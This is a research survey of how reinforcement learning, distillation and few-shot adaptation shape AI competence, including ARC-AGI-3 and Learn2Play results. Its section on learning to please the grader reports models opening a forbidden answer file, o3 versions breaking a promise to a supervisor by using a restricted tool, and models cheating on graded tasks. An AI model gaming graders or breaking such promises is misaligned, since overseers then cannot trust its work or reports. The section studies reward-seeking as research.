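A more serious objection is that the training may have been too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some puzzles where the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, though, the trained model did worse than the starting model when both had many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would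 have predicted. The starting model had also learned from the outputs of a larger model trained with reinforcement learning, so it was not purely pretrained.

AlphaZero started with random moves, so its success shows that graded practice can create skill where there was none. But it always played against a copy of itself, so it won about as often as it lost and its results stayed informative. Mathematics problems have a fixed difficulty, so a model with no skill may fail every attempt and learn little from the grades.

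*Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that the weights of many different specialists lie close to those of a pretrained model. Its training method, RandOpt, makes random changes to the weights, keeps the versions that score best on a task and combines their predictions. That random changes can find specialists gives some support to the view that a model learns most of what it needs for these tasks in pretraining. However, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that a small change in weights can still make a large difference to behaviour.

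The two sides disagree less about long tasks. Suppose a task requires ten steps in a row and the pretrained model gets each right 1% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is one in 10<sup>20</sup>, so it would fail in any practical number of attempts. If practice on the separate steps raises each to 90%, the chance becomes 35%. The model can then complete a task it previously could not, even though it already got each step right occasionally. Competence means reliable success, so a model that goes from 1% to 90% has gained competence even if it has learned no new idea.

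### Does varied practice make a general problem-solver?

The bet depends on how far such gains carry over to tasks outside the training. Ord expects them to carry over poorly. Training a DeepMind program on one Atari game usually made it harder for the program to learn another, and DeepMind's superhuman Go player couldn't have beaten a child at noughts and crosses. Pretraining had the opposite effect because the text covered thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, and users kept discovering abilities the developers didn't know about. Ord predicts fewer such discoveries as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training.

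Chetan Rane, who runs Scale AI's training-environment business, told Kantrowitz that some generalisation does happen but that "there are fundamental limitations". He has a financial interest in this view, because Scale would sell fewer environments if a handful were enough. Patel draws a similar conclusion from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short inputs may perform worse on long ones. Patel questions why skill would carry over from office tasks to building a business if it doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

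*CrossEnv* (2026) tests a small version of the bet. Starting from the same model, it compares practice on tasks confined to one environment with practice on tasks that span several. The cross-environment version did better on all three agent tests. It was better at reusing the output of earlier steps, continuing to later ones, and meeting all of a task's conditions at once. This supports the case for variety. But on one of the three tests, it only matched the original model. Fine-tuning on examples, which came before both kinds of practice, had lowered the score on that test, and the cross-environment practice only restored it.

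### Learning to please the grader

An automatic grader checks only part of what a model does, so training can reinforce habits that nobody wanted. The interpretability company Goodfire gave models math puzzles and a file of the answers, and told them not to open the file. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that, with ordinary graded training, the models learned to look at the file almost every time.

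A habit can spread without even helping. Suppose a model mentions its grader in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts pass 60% of the time while the others pass 50% of the time. Perhaps it just happens to mention the grader more often on easy problems. The mention then appears in 0.12/0.52 = 23% of the successful attempts, so a model trained to imitate its successes will mention the grader more often than before. Evolutionary biologists describe the same effect with the Price equation. If a trait doesn't change as it passes from one round to the next, its average changes by

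Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

where the covariance measures how far trait and reward rise and fall together. Here it is 0.016, and 0.016/0.52 gives the same rise of three percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) followed patterns of activity inside a model while it practised school mathematics problems. Whether a pattern went together with correct answers at the start was associated with whether training strengthened or weakened it, though the size of the change varied.

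One trait that might spread this way is attention to the grader itself. A model that does what its users want and a model that does whatever earns a good grade behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these motives by changing what a model believed about the preferences of graders and users. They made two copies of a model and trained each to predict invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users or developers preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The more each copy's coding style follows the grader's preference described in its documents, the more reward-seeking the model is.

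The test used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run, without the safety training that a released model gets. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more than earlier ones did. The models' preferences between users, developers and the law changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

Another test tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

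| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest mainly when it had reason to think that honesty would score well, so the 9% alone would overstate its honesty. Before seeing any of the documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% case.

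The effect may depend on the model or how it was trained. On December 4, 2026, the LessWrong user vigji described trying to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released versions from before and after graded practice (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The effect didn't appear. This was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

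*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026), published the day before, offers a reason why the amount of variety might matter. It gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if 1,000 rounds of practice cover ten environments equally, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100 rounds of reinforcement. If they cover 1,000 environments, the trick gets one round. A strategy that works everywhere can gain from all 1,000 rounds in both cases.

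*Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, sufficiently diverse training can make it dominant, and the rarer it is, the more diversity this takes. That is a problem for the developers' bet. They want variety because careful problem-solving works across environments, but reward-seeking does too, and variety can't favour careful problem-solving if both earn the same grades.

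Reward-seeking may stay confined to settings that look like graded tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed graded tasks they could find. It cheated readily, but it did no worse than the normal version on ethical tests unrelated to cheating or grading. For example, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot, and complied only when the prompt said that its answer would be graded and a grader was plainly visible.

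Developers have also reduced the cheating. In a test of 25 scenarios by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Models from several other companies cheated more than 10% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. But a low rate of cheating doesn't rule out reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) explains that a reward-seeker can behave well because it expects good behaviour to earn reward, and that a model can also cheat out of narrow habit without considering the grader.

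### Practice for judgement

Judgement matters most where no program can determine the right choice, such as which of two worried patients should get a clinic's last appointment. Graded practice can still train some judgement about how to reach a goal. A model that looks for proofs has to decide which approach is promising and when to give up on it, and the proof checker eventually shows whether those decisions led to a proof, but not whether the theorem was worth proving.

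Even in science, where evidence eventually settles many questions, the grade can come too late to be useful. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* gives the example of the Earth's motion around the Sun. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but nobody measured such a shift until 1838. When Copernicus published his theory in 1543, it predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's ancient system, so a grader that scored predictions would have scored Ptolemy's higher. Astronomers accepted Copernicus's theory long before 1838, using a kind of judgement that, according to the essay, nobody understands well enough to turn into a grading program.

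Developers can ask people to grade such choices instead, but then the model learns what people approve of. Booth recounts that training chatbots on users' ratings made them more polite and more inclined to flatter.

Some evidence suggests that better habits can spread too. OpenAI mixed a small number of realistic conversations into its usual reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and admitting uncertainty. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests for deception and cheating, which suggests that the model learned something broader than how to answer medical questions. But a model that had become better at predicting what graders reward might improve on the same tests.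 Højmark and colleagues' method could help tell these explanations apart, because it measures whether the good behaviour survives when the model expects the grader to reward something else.

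## How cheaply can one system's competence be passed to another?

Passing on a trained model's competence can be as simple as copying a file. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights, which at one byte each would take about 21 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. Given the same inputs and the same random choices, the copy behaves essentially like the original. People can't copy their skills this way. A surgeon with thirty years of practice can explain and demonstrate an operation, but every trainee still has to learn to perform it.

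Exact copying requires access to the weights and enough hardware to run the same network. It doesn't help a company that wants a smaller model or can use a rival's model only over the internet. Copying also doesn't combine two specialist models into one, and averaging their weights often produces a bad model. In a comparison that VESSL AI cites on its company blog, averaging scored 0.328, a more careful merging method scored 0.857, and distillation scored 0.937.

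Luo, Wang and colleagues point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* that some of an agent's competence lies outside its weights. In their example, a coding agent updates a program for a new version of a software library. It replaces an outdated command everywhere, finds that this broke something else, undoes the change and makes a narrower one. Another agent could learn the lesson through training, read it in a saved note, or work in a harness that always runs all the tests.

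### Learning from the teacher's answers

A student with a different network has to learn from the teacher's behaviour. In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes out solutions, including its reasoning, and the student trains to predict them token by token. In the best-known case, DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, with reinforcement learning, then used about 800,000 examples to train smaller models to imitate it.

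A common test of such models is AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition with 30 hard problems. *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports scores of 55.5% and 69.7% for the distilled models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 72.6% for the version with 32 billion weights and 79.8% for R1 itself. The largest of these three distilled models therefore came close to R1 without any reinforcement learning of its own.

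Each further gain takes many more examples. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, trained a model with 8 billion weights on answers to 400,000 questions, and it scored 60%. Extending the trend, the company estimated that reaching 70% would take about two million questions.

The student also sees only the situations its teacher gets into, so its small errors can compound, as in other kinds of imitation.

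### Letting the student act while the teacher scores

DeepSeek merged its specialist models using on-policy distillation, in which the student does the task and the teacher scores every token. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the penalty is log(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. If they give it the same probability, the penalty is zero.

Thinking Machines Lab compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Imitating a teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of your own moves. As in DAgger, the student trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to, so it doesn't encounter them for the first time after deployment.

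In an example from the company, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher's scores penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable by then.

Alibaba's developers compared the costs for a small Qwen3 model that had already learned from a teacher's answers. The table also gives the model's scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions.

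| | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| Hours of work on AI chips | not reported | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab then raised its own student from 60% to 70% on AIME. It estimated that reaching 70% by imitation would take two million of the teacher's answers. Compared with that estimate, its method used a ninth of the computation if the teacher's answers already existed, and about a thirtieth if the student's developers also had to generate them.

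Another of the company's experiments does not rely on that estimate. The company trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached its teacher's score in fewer than ten updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used between a fiftieth and a hundredth of the computation. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for a strategy that works, and a student can learn the final strategy without repeating the search. In another test, a student made 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, which the teacher scored. The student then roughly matched the teacher on AIME.

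As in graded practice, the student must already have some competence, because the teacher can only score what the student writes. Developers therefore usually train the student to imitate written answers first. The scoring can also be brittle on long tasks, according to the blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026), which discusses a later paper on the method's failures.

Large developers have nevertheless adopted the method. DeepSeek used it in V4 to replace a whole stage of mixed reinforcement learning, VESSL AI reports, but still trained the specialist teachers with reinforcement learning. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

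### Four recordings

An agent's actions change what it sees next, so a student agent might need a lot of fresh interaction to learn from a teacher. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how little interaction a student could learn from in *Distilling Visual Agents from Limited Interaction Experience*. The student had 4 billion weights and the teacher 27 billion. The tasks included walking to a target in simulated rooms and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

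The student first attempted the training tasks on its own, which produced 120 recordings of navigation and 128 of Sokoban. A program chose four from each set based on how many kinds of decision they covered and how closely they resembled the rest. The four navigation recordings contained 66 decisions, and the four Sokoban recordings contained only ten. During training, the student wrote 6,400 new responses per task to these decisions, and the teacher scored every token. The new actions were not carried out, so this stage required no further interaction.

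| | Navigation | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 49.17% | 60.16% |
| Student after imitating the teacher's answers at the same decisions | 74.17% | 76.17% |
| Student after on-policy distillation | 82.08% | 85.55% |
| Teacher | 85.00% | 88.28% |

On-policy distillation closed more than 90% of the gap to the teacher on both tasks. Fresh interaction on the same four tasks gave almost the same results, 82.50% and 84.38%. The recordings probably worked so well because they were the student's own and covered situations it tended to get into.

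The main results come from single training runs, and Zhou and colleagues had looked at the test tasks during development. On a separate set of navigation tasks, the student rose from 45.83% to 76.67%, closing 78% of the gap. The Sokoban maps were small, with one box and solutions of at most five moves. Part of the gain came from learning to write valid commands. A larger student, with 9 billion weights, gained only 7 points on navigation from the same recordings, but 19 from fresh interaction on all the training tasks.

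The method also took more work than "four recordings" suggests. It reduced the varied experience needed, but not the computation. The student first had to make the whole pool, another model had to annotate it, and training went over each Sokoban decision about 640 times on average.

### A thousand examples

Two projects in 2025 found that a model can improve greatly at mathematics by training on very few written solutions. In one, Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 questions, collected a Google Gemini model's reasoning and answers, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 AI chips. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when a program sometimes added the word "Wait" as the model was about to stop reasoning.

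The choice of questions made a difference. Training on a random thousand gave 36.7%, compared with 50.0% for the selected thousand. Training on all 59,000 available examples gave 53.3%, which is too close to 50.0% to count as better on a test of 30 problems. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the selected thousand correct, so the student seems to have learned how to work through problems more than a set of answers.

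Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained the same model on 817 examples, and it scored 57.1% on AIME. They measured the starting model at 16.5% instead of 26.7%, so scores from the two projects are only roughly comparable. Both teams concluded that the model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and that the examples showed it how to use this knowledge by reasoning at length.

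The best evidence for this reading is a comparison with an older model, Qwen1.5. It had the same design and number of weights, but its pretraining included less good material on mathematics and code. After training on the same 817 examples, it scored only 10.0% on AIME, so the examples alone were not enough.

The number of examples doesn't measure the work that went into producing them. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and used strong reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, to find the hard ones and write many of the solutions. Their model, trained on a thousand examples, also scored below the 72.6% that DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size reached with 800,000.

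### Does the student learn the ability or only the style?

In 2023, many developers trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that this improved the models' style and ability to follow instructions, but not their factual accuracy, coding or problem-solving. The people hired to rate the answers had trouble noticing these weaknesses. The study recommended starting with better pretrained models, which fits what happened with Qwen1.5. The small models were much weaker than today's, so the result shows a danger of imitation rather than a permanent limit.

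A later paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), seemed to show a deeper problem. It compared copies of one model trained with equal computation, either on correct answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) or by reinforcement learning. In a navigation task described in text, the copies learned to give directions such as "north" but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The model initially got 80.8% of the test steps right. Reinforcement learning raised that share to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

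Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced this kind of failure in Sokoban and a card game. They found that the model had learned to ignore its instructions because they never changed during training. When told to write "1" for up, it still wrote "up". Its answers scored well under the old rules, so it had kept the skill and was only using the wrong words. Training with randomly chosen words for the four directions largely fixed this. After also adding written reasoning to the training examples, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning, even on harder puzzles than those in training.

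Short training can also make imitation look less effective than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics solutions alone. Its performance in other subjects often fell at first and then recovered. After eight passes through the data, its coding score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and its science score from 44.1% to 63.3%. Weaker models given the same solutions mostly learned to write at length, much like the imitators of 2023. The training also made models more likely to answer harmful requests.

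The amount of data matters too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noted in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that reinforcement learning usually gets several attempts at each problem, while supervised training often gets one correct solution. When they gave both methods the same number of attempts, about 138,000, supervised training did as well on reasoning outside mathematics. About 98,000 of these attempts had wrong final answers but may still have contained useful steps. Larger sets also included more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. The best mixture took 90% of its examples from a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model, and it did better than reinforcement learning.

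### Whose experience distillation saves

These corrections show that examples can teach a skill that transfers, but somebody still has to produce the examples, and here the student models avoided practice that their teachers had already done. Lin and colleagues got their written reasoning from a model that had first practised each task with reinforcement learning, and most of Hou and colleagues' best mixture also came from such a model.

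Distillation also helps little when the teacher is no better at the task than the student. In a harder version of the navigation task, the larger student that Zhou and colleagues tested succeeded 25.83% of the time before distillation, slightly more often than its teacher, and 24.58% of the time afterward.

The compute saved therefore depends on how many students learn from one teacher. If practising a skill takes 18,000 chip-hours and distilling it into another model takes 1,800, roughly the figures for Qwen3, then ten models that practise separately need 180,000 chip-hours. If one practises and teaches the other nine, they need 34,200 in total, including 18,000 for the first model's practice.

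## Can an AI system adapt to something new after little experience?

In a setting that is new to everyone, a learner has no teacher to copy, so it matters how quickly it can learn for itself. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in gaining new skills, relative to the prior knowledge and experience that a system brings to a task. Suppose two people play a new card game equally well after one evening, but one has played similar games for years and the other has never played cards. By Chollet's definition, the beginner showed more intelligence.

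Developers need an AI agent to cope quickly with a new setting, but they may not mind if it took years of simulated practice to gain that ability.

### Practising how to learn

Practice can make a system a faster learner. Suppose a program plays many rounds of a game with two closed boxes. At the start of each round, a coin toss decides which box holds the prize, and the prize stays there for all ten trials. A program that always opens the left box wins five prizes per round on average. One that remembers where the prize was and chooses accordingly wins 9.5 on average, because only its first choice is a guess. Reinforcement learning therefore favours the second strategy. After training, the program needs one trial to find out where the prize is in a new round. Its weights don't change during the round, since it learns by using its memory.

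DeepMind's Adaptive Agent did this on a large scale in 2023. It trained in a simulated three-dimensional world where the rules and goals varied from task to task, and the training program prioritised tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. The agent had several trials at each task, and its memory lasted across them. On new tasks, it experimented, settled on a strategy and improved about as quickly as human players, with no change to its weights. The robot hand that adjusted to each new cube had learned to do so in much the same way.

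The agent looked like a remarkably quick learner in the final test, but its long practice had given it far more experience of that simulated world than the people had. By Chollet's definition, that counts against it. Every test task came from the same world, so the results don't show how the agent would have done in a different one.

### Games without instructions

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, which was meant to make memorised answers useless. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

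*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, argues that leading models now do well on both partly because they have trained on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. The foundation once gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers.

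The foundation's third test consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, and they contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers required that a program pressing keys at random fail to win levels after the first within a million steps.

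The designers also used a form of compression to check that the games were different enough. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a person needs *h* actions to complete a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

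An AI that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. In practice, the second AI would be stopped at 50 actions and score nothing, because ARC Prize limits costs by ending a run after five times the human number of actions. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an AI that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. Reasoning between actions does not affect the score, so the test measures how much interaction a player needs, not how much computation it uses.

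At first, *h* came from the second-best of about ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, a lucky early choice could produce a count that good reasoning could not match. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median player for each level. It also allowed scores of up to 115% on levels completed very efficiently, so that one poor level no longer ruled out a perfect total. The two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

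ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by people because at least two players completed each one. But in its figures for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. The human median covers only people who completed the level, so a model that matches it has matched successful players rather than typical ones.

### From under 1% to 100%

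When the test came out in March 2026, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. ARC Prize then studied 160 runs by two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, these models often identified what a single action did without working out how the whole game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 found within six steps that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to aim the container and copy the picture in the corner.

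The models also misidentified new games as old ones. GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks. What a model has learned from records can therefore slow it down in a new setting if it treats the setting as familiar too early.

Scores then rose quickly. The table combines scores up to November 20 from ARC Prize's *Results* with those ARC Prize announced on December 4, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

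| Model | Month of release or test, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four models at launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

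ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the last two columns. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, far above its best score in the standard one.

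Part of the apparent jump in September came from the harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores came from different harnesses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In July, OpenAI had reported 38.3% for Sol with its hidden reasoning kept and its history condensed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI called this a tripling, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games. Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses built for the test. In the standard harness, the best score still rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about eight months.

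Astra's low number of actions is more surprising than its score. In OpenAI's harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after learning to win, but it now finds that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

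Astra reduced the amount of interaction it needed, but not the amount of computation. The run that scored 99.9% covered 55 games and cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. In another harness, where it could write and run code, it began one game by writing a program to find its way through a maze. When guards and patrols appeared, it wrote more programs to deal with them, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. This is a small version of how scientists build and test models.

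Most cheaper models still do poorly at these games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's contest, where entries must be open-source and run offline, the research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the grand prize went unclaimed.

### How unfamiliar were the games?

Developers can't simply train on the games that determine the official score, because those games are private and differ from the public ones. But *ARC-AGI-3* warns that practice on many imitation games could raise scores without making a model more adaptable elsewhere, and the format was public before Anthropic developed Opus 5. Opus 5 scored twenty times as high as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5% according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

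The gain was much smaller on Witness, a private test that Guanghan Ning built from other interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, although he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

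Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the one bad result could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 also beats Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. If Ning is right about the training, Opus 5 resembles the Adaptive Agent, which learned quickly within a family of tasks it had practised. Such practice is still a useful shortcut, because many new situations at work belong to a familiar family.

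ARC-AGI-3 is also simpler than most real settings. Nothing moves until the player acts, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and each game has a fixed goal. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are less complex and open-ended than the real world. A clinic's new booking software is much like one of these games because it responds to every click at once, but an agent may wait weeks to find out that it handled a patient badly.

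### Twenty games with strange rules

A second test, *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026), measures how players improve over repeated attempts. It has 20 text games with hidden rules that often contradict common sense. In one office game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't, so a model can't do well just by recalling how offices work. Models play most games five times and the five hardest ten times, with their weights fixed.

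Scores are percentages of a reference score, which for most games is the best possible result. Li and colleagues report the peak, the average, the gain from the first few attempts to the last few, and the slope of a straight line fitted to all the attempts. If a player scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70, the peak is 70 and the average is 46. The gain from the first two attempts (average 25) to the last two (average 65) is 40, and the slope is 13 points per attempt.

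The test covered eleven models in OpenCode, a harness that lets a model use files and run programs. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game, without AI tools or code.

| Player | Peak | Average | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
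| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

The first row overstates the human lead because it combines more than one student. Li and colleagues picked the student with the highest peak separately for each game, whereas each model's peak is an average over three runs. The average student peaked lower than ten of the eleven models. Still, some people found strategies that the models missed, and Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 did not carry over to these games.

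The top students varied their play more than Opus 5 did. In games that stayed the same between attempts, the average similarity between consecutive action sequences, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 for the students and 0.66 for Opus 5. After a drop in score, the students set a personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 5, though the student figure is based on only 39 drops. The models tended to settle for a strategy that worked fairly well. The models did better in games that required long, exact sequences or calculation. In one such game, the two best students had almost stopped testing the hidden rules by their fourth attempt.

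Half of the games change their characters, objects or layout between attempts but keep the underlying rule. This tests whether a player has learned the rule or only memorised what worked before. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when nothing changed, but by only 2.2 when the details changed. Opus 5's improvement fell less, from 4.1 to 3.5. In the office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 started testing each new boss from scratch. Weaker models sometimes carried over the wrong thing. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu even though the menu had changed.

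### Raw records or rules of thumb?

Li and colleagues also compared ways of passing experience from one attempt to the next, which is relevant to Ana's claim that nobody can replace experience with a set of rules of thumb. One method put the complete records of earlier attempts into the model's input. Others condensed them. Reflexion wrote down lessons after each attempt, ReasoningBank collected reusable pieces of reasoning, EvoTest rewrote the model's instructions, and Agent Workflow Memory saved procedures from successful attempts only. The table gives each method's average score, with the gain in brackets.

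| What the model keeps | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 (+0.3) | 36.6 (−5.1) | 30.5 (−0.1) |
| Complete records | 48.0 (+16.9) | 48.2 (+11.4) | 37.3 (+5.9) |
| Lessons (Reflexion) | 40.4 (+14.8) | 48.8 (+11.6) | 34.4 (+3.6) |
| Reasoning (ReasoningBank) | 40.1 (+8.3) | 45.3 (+12.3) | 32.5 (−0.4) |
| New instructions (EvoTest) | 48.0 (+1.8) | 51.3 (+9.4) | 31.8 (+7.4) |
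| Successful procedures (Agent Workflow Memory) | 37.0 (+4.8) | 37.8 (+0.7) | 28.9 (−2.9) |

Kimi K3 scored highest or tied for highest on every measure with complete records. Opus 5 had its highest average and highest peak with EvoTest, which condenses experience. GPT-5 Mini had its highest average with complete records but its highest peak with written lessons. Saved procedures helped none of the three models much, perhaps because the procedures leave out failures.

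One run shows how condensing the record can go wrong. In a game about making gems, Opus 5 combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. EvoTest turned this failure into an instruction never to try any combination of the more valuable gems, which ruled out one that would have worked. The full record would have shown that the model had tried only one pair. Li and colleagues caution that this case doesn't prove condensing caused the overall differences.

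Kimi K3 and Opus 5 peaked at 68.5 and 74.5 respectively in OpenCode, where the model decides when to look back at earlier feedback or run a calculation. Both peaks were higher than with any of the fixed methods. GPT-5 Mini reached only 34.0 in OpenCode, well below the 48.7 it scored with no memory of earlier attempts. More freedom seems to help only models that are good enough to use it. The choice of harness mattered for strong models too, since Opus 5's peak rose to 81.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

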